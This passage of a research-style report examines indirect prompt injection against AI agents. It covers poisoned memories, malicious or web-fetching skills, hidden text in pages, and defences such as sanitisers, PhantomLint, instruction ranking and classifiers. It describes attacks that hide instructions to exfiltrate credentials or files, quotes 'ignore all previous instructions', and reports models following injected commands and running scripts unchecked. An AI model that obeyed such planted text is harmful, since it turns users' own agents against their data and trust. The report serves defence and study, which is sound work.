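The example also shows a gap in defences that cover only one run. Once an agent has read a web page, Saxton's safeguard blocks it from writing or sending anything for the rest of that run. If a poisoned page gets into memory through some permitted route, the next run starts without that restriction. The safeguard would still work if the memory recorded where each note came from and reading a note from the web triggered the same block.

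Researchers have also demonstrated memory attacks on Microsoft Copilot. According to daily.dev's summary of a talk at the DEF CON security conference in Singapore, they combined false memories with a way to send data out. After a single compromise, an attacker could collect emails and passwords from the victim's later conversations. Microsoft fixed the flaws in early 2026.

On 18 August 2026, Microsoft fixed another set of Copilot flaws, which Varonis had reported the previous December under the name CoSnitch. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a specially written link that ran a prompt automatically and sent out the user's data. According to the United Nations University, the researchers also found that invisible instructions on a web page could enter Copilot's memory when a user asked for a summary of the page. The false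 memories were stored with the account, so they survived password changes and moves to a new device. Users could reliably remove them only by reviewing and resetting Copilot's memory, and anyone affected before the fix may still need to do so.

Documents can carry an instruction forward even if the assistant has no memory. On 28 July 2026, the researcher Håkon Måløy disclosed that Microsoft 365 Copilot could copy hidden text from a Word document into new files it created. Option One Tech's *The August 2026 Cybersecurity Briefing* (2026) explains that Word removes the text's colour and size before passing it to the model, so the model can't distinguish white text from any other text. An employee could share the new file with colleagues who had never received the original, and the colleagues' assistants would read the instruction in a document written by someone the colleagues trust.

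## Skills that fetch web content

When a user asks an agent to read a web page, the task usually ends with the answer. A skill, however, contains a procedure that the agent follows whenever a matching task comes up. If that procedure includes opening web pages, the agent adds text written by strangers to its context each time, often while nobody is looking at the pages.

### How an agent loads a skill

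A skill is a folder whose only required file, SKILL.md, has a header with the skill's name and description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder may also contain scripts, reference documents and templates. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen agent products now support it.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent loads these files in stages. At startup, the name and description of every installed skill go into the system message. When a request seems to match a description, the model reads all of SKILL.md with an ordinary command for opening files. It opens the other files only if the instructions refer to them. If the instructions call for a script, the agent runs it and receives only the output, so the model may never see the code.

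Loading files on demand saves space in the context, but it also means that a skill's instructions can arrive as tool output, just as a web page does. Models that have learned to distrust instructions in tool outputs must therefore make an exception for skills. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Skill-Inject* that defences that search data for instructions don't help, because a skill consists of instructions and the difficulty is telling which ones are bad.

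Installing a skill usually lets it direct anything the agent can do, such as reading files, running programs and sending requests. The user approves the skill with only its declared actions in mind, but the approval covers every action available to the agent, in this session and later ones. The skill's header can list the tools it may use, but the standard doesn't require software to enforce the list. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Claude Code takes the list into account when authorising tools, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other agents, ignores it.

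Permission for one action can also extend to another. In *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*, Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025) added a "backup" step to Anthropic's PowerPoint skill. The step ran a Python script that uploaded the presentation to an outside server. When Claude Code asked for permission to run Python while editing a slide, the researchers chose the option not to be asked again. Claude Code then usually ran the upload without asking again.

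### Malicious skills, hostile pages and remote instructions

Reviewers can find the harmful instructions or code in a malicious skill by inspecting its folder, but this won't reveal an attack from a malicious page that a benign skill fetches.

Some skills have the agent fetch instructions from a web address and follow them. These instructions might be an installation guide or a newer version of the skill. Whoever controls the address can change the instructions after a reviewer has approved the skill, without touching any of the skill's files.

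Agents fetch both hostile pages and remote instructions, but they are supposed to use the text differently. An agent reads a product page for prices, so a command to send an email is out of place there and a model may recognise it as an injection. A harmful step in an installation guide looks like part of the task, because the agent is meant to follow the guide. This is consistent with Andrews's finding that Claude models tended to obey HTTP headers only when the user had told them to.

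### A price-monitoring skill

Suppose a small retailer installs a legitimate skill that checks 50 competing products every morning. The skill's instructions tell the agent to open each product page, find the price, record it in a spreadsheet and email the owner if a price has fallen by more than 10%. The table shows what the model reads.

| Stage | Text that enters the context | Who wrote it | In the skill's folder? |
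|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | Name and description | The skill's author | Yes |
| Morning check begins | All of SKILL.md | The skill's author | Yes |
| Choosing what to check | List of product addresses | The retailer | No |
| Opening a product page | Descriptions, reviews and any hidden text that survives extraction | Shops, sellers and customers | No |
| Comparing prices | Yesterday's spreadsheet | The agent, from earlier pages | No |

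The agent needs permission to open web pages, edit the spreadsheet and send email. A seller on one of the shopping sites could use white text to hide an instruction in a product description, such as one to email the spreadsheet to the seller. A typical text extractor would return the instruction with the price. The agent already has the file and a way to send it, so the skill has all three parts of the lethal trifecta even though its author made no mistake.

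The seller could also use the hidden text to state a false price. This fits the task much better, since the agent opened the page to find a price, and it needs no permissions beyond those the skill already uses. The retailer might then cut its own price to match an offer that doesn't exist. The agent would also record the false price in the spreadsheet and read it back into its context the next morning.

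The files in the skill's folder are the same whether the sellers are honest or hostile, so a reviewer can't tell which they are by reading them. A trial run would show only what the pages contained that day. The reviewer can still judge from the files how exposed the skill is. For example, if a script extracts the price and returns only a number, the rest of the page stays out of the context, although the number could be wrong.

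There is little direct evidence on how often pages like this mislead an agent that is using a skill. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites *Skill-Inject* as demonstrating that retrieved content can lead an agent outside the scope of the skill that fetched it. But *Skill-Inject* tested injections in the skills' own files, not in pages the skills fetched, so its results are about malicious skills. The earlier tests of summaries and fake documentation sites are closer to the retailer's situation, though they used ordinary requests instead of skills.

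### Instructions in the skill's own files

*Skill-Inject* contains 202 pairs of an injection and a task, based on 23 skills. Some injections are plainly harmful, such as encrypting the user's files and deleting the originals. Others, such as uploading a backup to an outside server, can be legitimate or harmful depending on the organisation's rules.

When the agents had no rule about whether the ambiguous actions were allowed, the rate at which they carried them out ranged from 41.0% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 79.0% with Gemini 3 Flash. These rates are a poor measure of security, because a user might want the backup. A rule forbidding the action generally lowered the rates, but not to zero. For the plainly harmful injections, the reported rates ranged from 8.5% with Haiku 4.5 to 68.3% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini.

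Moving the harmful code from SKILL.md into a script raised the success rate from 53.8% to 71.8% for ambiguous injections and from 53.7% to 62.8% for plainly harmful ones. Schmotz and colleagues found that models often ran the scripts without checking them, which is a drawback of a loading system that lets a model use a script's output without reading its code.

Instructions can also be hidden in a skill's HTML comments. *When Skills Lie*, by Wang and colleagues, tested this in February 2026 on DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air. The user asked each model to format code, and the researchers supplied either a clean skill or the same skill with a comment at the end. The comment contained instructions to list environment variables (settings that often include passwords and access keys), read credential files and send data to an outside server.

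Both models asked for the code or its location when given the clean skill, but each proposed at least one of the sensitive tool calls when the skill contained the comment. The researchers then added a short prompt telling the models to treat skills as untrusted, not to read or send sensitive data without the user's permission, and to report suspicious hidden instructions. Both models then stopped proposing the calls and pointed out the hidden text.

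The paper gives one yes-or-no outcome for each model in each condition, six in all. It shows that a hidden comment can change which tools a model proposes, but not how often this happens. Wang and colleagues write that the prompt "reliably" prevented the attack, but one outcome per model can't establish that. The defended condition also included software that blocked sensitive actions. That software probably doesn't explain the result, because the researchers counted an attack as successful if the model proposed the calls, whether or not anything ran. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show that either model would have stolen a password.

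Hidden comments also occur in published skills. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, describe a code-review assistant with 312 GitHub stars whose hidden comments contained instructions for the agent to approve any code labelled "security-exempt" and periodically send parts of the conversation to an outside "analytics" address.

### A setup page that changed after review

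In June 2026, the security company AIR tested what happens when a skill's instructions are on a page that the skill's publisher can edit. AIR presented its skill as a way to build marketing pages with Stitch, a Google design tool. In the skill, AIR instructed the agent to install software by following the documentation at a web address that looked official but belonged to AIR. According to The Hacker News (2026), the address at first led to the genuine Stitch documentation.

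AIR submitted the skill to a public collection with about 36,000 GitHub stars, and the maintainers accepted it after a few days. This made the skill appear to have 36,000 stars of its own. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those used by the skills.sh catalogue, all marked it safe. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else. AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents this way, including some on corporate accounts. Nobody has confirmed the figure, and AIR was about to launch a marketplace for vetted skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* says AIR gained control of the agents. The demonstration did not go that far, but a hostile script could have used any access the agents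 had.

The main lesson, however many agents AIR reached, is that the scanners checked the files they received, and those files never changed. Tying the user's approval to an exact copy of the skill would not have helped either, because the installed copy would still have matched the approved one. A reviewer could have noticed that the address didn't belong to Google, but that clue would be missing if an attacker took over a site that did belong to the software's maker.

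Legitimate publishers also use remote instructions. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, supplied a skill that checked for a new version of itself every few hours and downloaded it. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) point out that this let Moltbook's operator, or presumably anyone who broke into its server, send new instructions to the agents of 1.5 million users. They don't report that anyone did so.

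### What the registry audits counted

A report by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at the security company Snyk, dated February 2026 and posted in May, covers 3,984 skills from ClawHub, the main registry for the OpenClaw agent, and the 100 most used skills on skills.sh. Their scanner combined fixed rules with language models that judged each skill, and people then checked some of the suspicious ones. They confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub. The table shows the share of skills flagged in the categories most relevant here.

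| Finding | ClawHub | skills.sh top 100 | Confirmed malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches untrusted third-party content | 17.7% | 9.0% | 54% |
| Relies on remote code or instructions | 2.9% | 2.0% | 21% |
| Contains a prompt injection | 2.6% | 0.0% | 91% |

The 17.7% figure represents about 705 skills that could bring an attacker's text into the context, such as the retailer's price monitor. About 41 of them were among the 76 confirmed malicious skills. The number of malicious skills could be higher, since the researchers didn't have time to check everything they flagged, but fetching web content clearly doesn't prove bad intent.

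For a benign skill to cause harm, a page it opens must contain an injection, the injection must remain after conversion, the model must follow it, and the agent must be able to carry it out. At the average rate in Khodayari and Acharya's crawl, the chance that any of the retailer's 50 pages contains an injection is about one in 2,500. The risk is probably higher on shopping sites, especially if a competitor targets the retailer.

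In an earlier and larger audit, Liu and colleagues collected 42,447 skills in December 2025 from two other marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. Removing duplicates, very short skills, non-English skills and those whose source had disappeared left 31,132. A rule-based scanner and a set of language-model filters picked out 12,847 candidates, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged that 8,126 of them had a real weakness, or 26.1% of the 31,132. About half of these skills had only minor problems, such as not specifying which version of another program to install.

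Prompt injection was the rarest of the four main categories, with 209 skills (0.7%). *Towards Secure Agent Skills* wrongly cites this audit as finding that injection was the most common weakness.

Liu and colleagues found hidden instructions in 31 of 1,218 skills sampled from a collection of 31,132. They deliberately included more of the rare problems in the sample, so neither 31 out of 1,218 nor 31 out of 31,132 is a sound estimate of the overall rate. The number of flagged skills with hidden instructions in the full collection should be between 31 and 209, or 0.1% to 0.7% of the collection.

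The count probably missed some malicious skills. When tested on 200 skills labelled by people, the scanner found 78.4% of those with prompt injections. The researchers also could not analyse 7,353 skills that had already disappeared, and marketplaces are more likely to remove malicious skills than harmless ones.

AIR scanned 142,836 skills and reported that 17,822 (12.5%) pointed to outside instructions that could change. Snyk's figure for remote code or instructions was only 2.9%, but the two companies used different definitions and collections of skills. The registries have also grown quickly. HiddenLayer, another security company, counted more than 70,000 skills on ClawHub in June 2026, so Snyk's audit covers a small, early part of ClawHub.

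The top 100 skills on skills.sh had no serious findings in February, but this also offers little reassurance about popular skills today. In July, a malicious skill distributed through the same site was installed more than 1.7 million times, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*. The hosting platforms removed it within twelve hours of a report, but copies remained on other sites and on users' machines.

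### How scanners label ordinary skills

Snyk's scanner also produces the safety labels on some skills.sh pages. Its warning W011 means a skill may expose the agent to third-party content. skills.sh's *claude-agent-sdk* (2026) shows this warning, rated medium risk, for a skill that describes how to use web search and fetch tools. The price monitor would also warrant this warning.

The warning can also appear for much weaker reasons. skills.sh's *anthropic-claude-development* (2026) shows it for a programming guide with an example that loads an image from a placeholder web address. A developer who adapts the code could load an untrusted image, but the guide doesn't send the agent to a hostile site.

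A separate warning, W012, covers addresses that can control the agent while it runs. skills.sh shows it for a skill that downloads other SKILL.md files and uses them to plan its work. W012 is more informative than W011 because it identifies text that the agent will treat as instructions. Neither warning means the scanner found an attack, and a skill without a warning may still fetch something dangerous, as AIR's did.

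Anthropic scans skills that organisations upload, and each scan results in a pass, a warning or a fail. A skill that passes installs normally, and one that fails is blocked because the scan detected malicious content. A warning means that Claude "couldn't fully verify" the skill, in Anthropic's words, and the user can continue after acknowledging a notice.

Stricter criteria can make almost any collection of skills look dangerous. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,500 ClawHub skills and found that more than 90% of the popular ones failed. Its system rejects a skill that fails any one of several checks. A company that used such a test to decide what to install would have to reject nearly everything or make so many exceptions that the test would be of little use.

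### Guidance on fetching skills

Anthropic advises users to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit untrusted ones thoroughly. For organisations, Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* rates scripts as a high concern, along with instructions to hide actions from users and references to MCP tools, which extend access beyond the skill. It also advises reviewers to look for web addresses and for code that makes network requests. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic's documentation warns about skills that fetch content from external addresses, because that content can change after someone has vetted the skill.

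Trusting the source helps most against malicious skills. It helps much less with the retailer's skill, which has an honest author but reads text from sellers the author doesn't know. A reviewer of that skill would need to list the sites it opens, find out who can write on them and check whether the agent treats text from those sites as data or as instructions.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that developers put everything a skill needs in its folder and leave updates to the marketplace. Developers can do this for setup guides and the skill's own instructions, and doing so would have prevented AIR's attack and Moltbook's automatic updates. But a skill that monitors prices needs current data, so it will always have to read pages that no reviewer has seen.

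The Hacker News also advises companies to find out which skills their staff have already installed, since many people installed them without review. It recommends rechecking a skill whenever something changes, including the pages it points to. That is feasible for a single installation guide, but for 50 product pages that change every day, the retailer would need software to check each page as it arrives, or limits on what the agent can do after reading it.

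## Removing hidden text before the model reads it

Software that checks a page before the model reads it can follow the principle that the model should receive only text that a person could have seen. Lan and Kaul (2026), in *The Cognitive Firewall*, call this "visual consistency". It gives sanitisers, which remove or flag suspect content before it enters the context, a test that doesn't depend on wording. White text on a white page fails the test whether or not it contains an attack. But the software has to find out how the page looks, and ordinary text extractors ignore that.

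### Dropping comments and metadata

The simplest sanitisers delete parts of the page that browsers never display. *Agentic Compilation* (2026), a paper on automating websites cheaply, describes one that goes through the HTML once and deletes scripts, style sheets, embedded graphics and any element set to display:none or visibility:hidden. These deletions cut the page's token count by up to 85%.

The sanitiser was meant to save money and stop the model from trying to use buttons that aren't on the screen, but it also removes several places where instructions can be hidden. For example, deleting scripts also deletes JSON-LD. However, the sanitiser is designed to keep custom data attributes, which can contain an instruction, and it has no rule for white, tiny or off-screen text.

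Converting a page to plain text usually removes comments and metadata, but it also removes the clues that other text was hidden. It would still pass most of the injections that Khodayari and Acharya found in ordinary page elements to the model, and the models they tested followed injections most often in plain text.

A sanitiser can avoid this trade-off by checking visibility first, while the styling is still available, and flattening only the text that passes.

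### Checking visibility in a browser

A browser combines all of a page's CSS, including any in separate files, into a final "computed" style for each element. Software can load the page in a browser and read each element's opacity, font size and colours from this style, and its size and position from the layout. To find text covered by another element, the software can use the browser to check which element is on top at a point within the text.

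Khodayari and Acharya used checks like these to classify text that they already knew was an injection. A sanitiser has to apply them to all the text on a page, where mistakes do more harm. With their thresholds, it could delete readable pale grey text, and everything below the first screen unless the software scrolled down first. Looser thresholds avoid these mistakes but let an attacker use text that barely passes the checks.

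Lan and Kaul built a looser check into a Chrome extension. It looks for text with an opacity below 0.1, a font size near zero or a position off the screen, but accepts screen-reader labels and text the user could scroll to. The check took an average of 0.06 milliseconds because the browser had already drawn the page for the user.

In the researchers' own test of 1,000 samples, about 240 hid an instruction with CSS, and the check blocked 89 of those, or 37%. The paper's lower figure of 13.1% is the share of all attacks blocked, including many that weren't hidden. The published algorithm tests only opacity and font size, but some samples placed text behind other elements, which may explain many of the misses. The prototype also doesn't calculate contrast, so white text on a white background would pass. In another test, the researchers put each character of an instruction in its own element,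 and the check caught none of these instructions.

### How PhantomLint compares text with an image

A style check can detect only the hiding methods that its developer thought of. PhantomLint, Murray's detector, looks for their common result instead, which is text that is in the file but not in the picture of the page. It works in six steps:

1. It divides the document into small blocks of text. In a web page, each text node is a block.
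2. It compares short, overlapping stretches of each block with ten phrases typical of hidden prompts, such as a request for a positive review. A small language model scores how similar they are in meaning, so the wording doesn't have to match exactly.
3. If nothing in the block is similar enough, it moves on to the next block.
4. If something is, it finds the smallest area of the page that contains the block, makes an image of that area and runs OCR on it.
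5. It lists the words in the stored text that the OCR program didn't find.
6. It reports a hidden prompt if the missing words overlap with the suspicious stretch from step 2.

Suppose a CV contains a sentence in white text telling a model that the candidate is well qualified. Step 2 picks out the sentence, the OCR program finds nothing in that area, and PhantomLint reports the sentence. If the sentence were black, the OCR program would find it and PhantomLint would report nothing. A postal address in white text would never reach the OCR step.

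The area in step 4 has to be small because the same words may appear elsewhere on the page. A paper about prompt injection might print an example in black and hide a copy in white. OCR of the whole page would find the black example, so the hidden copy would seem visible.

Murray tested PhantomLint on 3,402 documents.

| Documents | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Files made to test known hiding methods | 26 | All detected |
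| Papers accepted at ICML 2025 | 3,257 | 3 false alarms (0.092%) |
| Real documents with a hidden prompt | 113 | All detected |
| Real documents with a visible prompt | 6 | None flagged |

OCR errors caused all three false alarms, two on letters from outside the English alphabet and one on very small print. The conference's organisers had reported hidden prompts in papers accepted that year, but PhantomLint found none in the files Murray downloaded. The authors had presumably removed the prompts by then, although the tool may have missed some.

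PhantomLint's perfect score on real documents is good evidence that comparing stored text with OCR works on real files, but little evidence that the tool can detect hidden instructions in unfamiliar words. Murray found most of these documents by searching Google for phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", which is also on PhantomLint's list. The tool would probably have missed the invisible quadratic equation in Howard's algebra quiz, because it resembles none of the ten phrases.

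PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds per ICML paper on a 2021 laptop, and 44 seconds per document in the other collection, which was mostly short CVs. At 68 seconds each, checking all the ICML papers takes about 62 hours. That is practical for a conference, which can check each submission once, but a user waiting for an agent to read a page would notice the delay.

Thienpreecha and Subramanian's detector for PDFs doesn't use OCR, and it missed only two injections in the CrackedPDFs test. Its false alarm rate of 4.0% was much higher than PhantomLint's, but half of the harmless files were harder to classify because they were copies of the injected documents with harmless changes in place of the injections. The detector was 95.9% accurate on the injected files and these copies, which implies that it flagged about 8% of the copies and that they accounted for nearly all its false alarms.

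The detector therefore almost never flagged an unaltered PDF. Its false positive rate in practice depends on how many ordinary PDFs have unusual but harmless features, such as the invisible text layer in some scanned documents. The collection didn't include any scanned documents of this kind.

### Filtering invisible characters

Invisible Unicode characters need no styling to stay hidden, so a check of colour, size and position can miss them. A filter can find them by their code points instead, even in plain text, but it has to allow for legitimate uses.

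The flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales triggered Microsoft's first rule because they contain tag characters. A more precise filter would accept tag characters only in the three exact sequences that encode these flags. If it accepted all tag text after a black flag emoji, an attacker could get a hidden instruction through by putting that emoji in front of it.

Zero-width characters need similar care. UnicodeFYI's *Invisible Character Detection and Removal* gives the example of a family emoji made of a man, a woman and a girl held together by two zero-width joiners. Graves recommends targeting the patterns that encode messages instead of removing every zero-width character. The zero-width binary version of "Language Log" is a run of 96 invisible characters, which is easy to distinguish from a single joiner between two emoji.

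The table compares the two approaches.

| Text | Invisible characters | Remove all of them | Remove only unexpected ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag of Wales | Six tag characters | Plain black flag | Unchanged |
| Family emoji | Two zero-width joiners | Three separate emoji | Unchanged |
| Some Indic words | Zero-width joiners | Letters may join wrongly | Unchanged |
| "Funding", split in two | One tag space | "Funding" | "Funding" |
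| Instruction in tag characters | One per letter | Instruction gone | Instruction gone |
| Instruction in zero-width binary | Eight per letter | Instruction gone | Instruction gone |

An attacker who knew about the second approach might spread the zero-width characters through the visible text to avoid long runs. To catch this, a filter could also count how many a passage contains. For an agent that reads only English business documents, removing all such characters may be better, since damaging an emoji matters less than missing a hidden instruction.

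Removing characters can also create new ones. AWS found this flaw in Java code often recommended for removing tag characters. Java stores each tag character as two halves, so an attacker can put a complete tag character between the two halves of another. When the code deletes the complete character, the outer halves join to form a new one. AWS's corrected version repeats the removal until the text stops changing and deletes any unpaired halves. Python stores text differently and needs only one pass.

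### Why normalisation comes before keyword matching

Normalisation converts text that looks the same into one standard form, here by removing stray invisible characters. Microsoft's advice after the phishing campaign is to "normalize before you match", so that a tag character inside "funding" can't hide the word from a filter.

Checking text before removing hidden characters can be dangerous. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Considerations*, last updated in 2014, describes a filter that searches for the word "delete". An attacker writes "deXlete", where X is a code point that later software will discard. The filter misses the word, the later software discards the X, and "delete" reaches its destination. An agent has the same problem if it checks a page for suspicious phrases before removing zero-width characters.

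Normalisation also destroys evidence of hidden text, so a filter should record unexpected invisible characters, and decode any message in them, before removing them. It can then search the cleaned text for suspicious phrases and pass exactly that text to the model. Microsoft treats tag characters outside flag emoji as a strong warning sign, since ordinary email rarely contains them. Its email filter can also render the message as an image and run OCR on it to recover the words the recipient sees.

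### Legitimate hidden text and the cost of rendering

Enforcing strict visual consistency would remove text that an agent needs. A screen-reader label may be the only text that explains what an icon does, and a collapsed menu may contain the option the user asked for. *Building Browser Agents* warns that an agent with poor information about what is on the screen may not be able to tell which control opens a hidden menu or date picker.

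An agent can recover some of the text in a collapsed menu by opening the menu and reading the page again, as a person would. But an attacker can put text in a collapsed section too, as Brave did with a spoiler tag in its test of Comet. A sanitiser has to treat such text as either visible or hidden, and either choice will sometimes be wrong.

The harm from mistaking harmless hidden text for an attack also depends on how the sanitiser responds. Lan and Kaul's extension blocks the whole request when it finds hidden text, so one transparent label could prevent the agent from using a harmless page. Deleting only the hidden element does less damage. Flagging it does the least, but leaves any instruction it contains in the context. PhantomLint reduces the problem by flagging text only if it is both hidden and suspiciously worded, so it would ignore most labels and menus.

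Visibility checks need a rendered page, and an agent that downloads only the HTML doesn't have one. With the 30-second wait that Khodayari and Acharya used, the retailer's price-monitoring skill would take 25 minutes to check its 50 product pages one at a time. A shorter wait saves time, but a script could then insert hidden text after the check. The sanitiser should therefore give the model the copy of the page it checked, rather than load the page again.

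### Pages that differ for agents

A visibility check examines the page the agent received, which may differ from the page its user would see. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, measured how often the two differ. They requested pages from 4,705 popular sites as an ordinary browser and under the names of various agents, including ChatGPT's, changing only the name within each comparison. Pages also vary between visits, for example when headlines rotate, so the researchers fetched each page several times as a browser and counted only differences larger than this variation.

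About 74% of sites sent "ChatGPT" the same page as the browser, 21% refused the request and 5% sent something different. Most of the differences were harmless, such as a simplified layout for any visitor that wasn't a browser. Only four sites sent text addressed to AI systems that was missing from the browser's copy. One, a major news publisher, sent agents a page containing a bank's sponsored text. Such text could pass every visibility check because it appears in large black letters in the agent's copy, even though the user would never see it.

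Chen and colleagues recommend that an AI search service also fetch pages as a browser and flag any text that appears only in the copy it received as an AI agent. This requires extra requests, and the service has to allow for normal variation between copies. Had the study not done so, 7.2% of its sites would, by chance, have seemed to treat agents differently.

The method could also miss a site that recognises an agent by its network address, because the site could send the poisoned page in response to both requests. The study may have missed such sites, since its requests were only labelled as coming from ChatGPT. Some sites do seem to check whether a request is genuine, because Anthropic's real fetcher received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to send to the researchers' imitation of it.

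### Visible instructions

Visibility checks don't stop visible instructions. Khodayari and Acharya confirmed few visible instructions, but Unit 42 found that visible text was the most common method in its own data. The visible note on Saxton's council page and the support ticket in the Supabase demonstration would both have passed a visibility check. A false price in an ordinary product description would pass too, and a phrase filter would also miss it because it contains no instruction.

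Giving the model only an image of the page removes most hidden text and can also weaken visible instructions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, tested six models on 191 documents, each as text and as page images. They inserted visible commands to add a marker to the answer, change its format or replace it with a fixed phrase. Every model followed the first two kinds of command less often when it read images. GPT-5-nano added the marker 78% of the time when it read text and never when it read images.

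The protection was uneven, however. Qwen3-VL-8B still replaced its answer 78% of the time when given images, compared with 99% when given text, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still followed 60% of the formatting commands. Larger type and sharper images made Qwen more likely to obey, so settings that make a page easier to read can also make an attack more effective.

Illegible text doesn't explain all the failed attacks, since the models could often copy out a command they hadn't followed. When Liu and colleagues gave Qwen an OCR transcript of the page instead of the image, it followed the commands far more often. An agent that uses OCR to remove hidden text and then passes the transcript to the model could therefore lose much of the protection that reading the image gives against visible commands.

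The models answered the original questions about as well with images as with text, scoring between 93% and 102% of their text scores. But on questions that required combining two passages, Qwen's score with images was only 62% of its score with text, while three of the other models did at least as well with images.

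## Limiting what a model does with hidden instructions

Sanitising removes a lot of hidden text, but visible commands, false claims and text hidden by new methods can still reach the model. Developers can train the model to act on such text less often, but training does not guarantee that it never will. They can also limit the harm by using software outside the model to make certain actions impossible, though this usually also blocks some things a user might want.

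### Ranking instructions by source

In a typical training example for teaching a model that tool output ranks lowest, the user sets a task and a tool returns useful data with a command mixed in. The model receives a reward for finishing the task without obeying the command.

This training needs a large supply of varied attacks, and people write them slowly. OpenAI therefore trained a model, GPT-Red, to produce them. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-Red learned through self-play and was rewarded for finding attacks that worked. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6, which became highly resistant to them. The company keeps GPT-Red separate from its public products so that attackers can't use it.

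Ranking instructions works much better when the conflict is between two messages than when it is inside a tool's output. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-ranked instructions. It failed on 3.77% of the indirect attacks, which arrive in tool outputs, or about 75 times as often. One likely reason is that the model has to use the facts in a web page while ignoring the commands, whereas it can completely disregard a user's attempt to cancel the developer's rules. Sentences such as "this product has moved to a new page" are hard to sort because they state a fact and also imply an instruction.

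Ranking instructions can also make a model less useful if it learns to apply the ranking too broadly. A model that refused every instruction from a tool would be very safe, but it couldn't follow an installation guide or a skill.

### Marking untrusted text

Developers can also mark text that comes from outside sources. Microsoft researchers tested several ways of doing this in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024). The simplest puts markers before and after the outside text. Another replaces every space in that text with an unusual character, so that the mark runs throughout and an attacker can't escape it by imitating the closing marker. A third encodes the whole text, for example in Base64. In each case, developers use the system message to explain the mark and tell the model not to follow instructions in the marked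 text.

The better versions cut the attack success rate from more than 50% to less than 2% on the GPT models of the time, with little effect on ordinary tasks. Encoding does harm ordinary tasks on weaker models, which make mistakes when they decode the text.

Marking takes a developer almost no effort, but a clear label is useful only if the model has learned to act on it. The warning that McCauley and colleagues tested helped Grok 4.20 but not Qwen. Many attacks still worked against ASIDE, even though an attacker can't forge its marks.

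### Classifiers that scan tool return values

A classifier is a separate model that scores each tool return value by how closely it resembles an attack. If the score passes a threshold, other software can drop the text, warn the main model or stop the task. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless pages.

False alarms matter because injections on ordinary web pages are rare. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of clean pages. At the rate Khodayari and Acharya found, one affected address in 124,000, it would raise about 1,250 false alarms for every injection it caught. The retailer's price monitor reads 50 pages each morning, so it would get a false alarm every two days on average. It might go for years without a real one, and the retailer would probably switch the classifier off.

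The same classifier would be much more useful for screening job applications. If about 1% of résumés contain a hidden injection, as the 2026 résumé study found, half of the classifier's flags would be correct.

Attackers can also write text that doesn't resemble an attack, like the office-style request in the EchoLeak email. More generally, defences that do well on a fixed set of attacks often do much worse against attackers who adapt to them.

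### Developers' results for 2026 models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's documents for its Claude models both include results from a benchmark of indirect prompt injections run by the security company Gray Swan. The attacks come from public contests. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one of these contests. Their co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the US and UK governments' AI testing bodies.

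The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. For the Gray Swan tests, it gives the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded.

| Model | Attacks | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, indirect | 1 | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | GPT-Red, indirect | 1 | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, indirect | 1 | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | 15 | 27.0% |
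| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | 15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |

The GPT-6 Sol figure comes from *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), and the Claude figures come from The Decoder. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the table doesn't cover either company's newest model.

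Comparisons between models from the same company are the most reliable. OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on, using 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests in early 2026. The attacks covered coding, tool use and operating a computer. Anthropic may have used a different selection of attacks or different safeguards, so differences in testing could explain part of the gap between Opus 5 and Astra.

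Switching to another model in the same family can affect resistance to hidden instructions as much as switching to another company's model. On GPT-Red's indirect attacks, GPT-6 Sol failed nearly 14 times as often as Astra.

Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent, and no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. That is a very good result, but if the scenarios were a random sample of the situations an agent meets, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.3%.

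In another OpenAI test, an agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board containing instructions to, for example, disclose private information or approve improper access. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. Astra never followed them, though it engaged with the board in 27% of runs.

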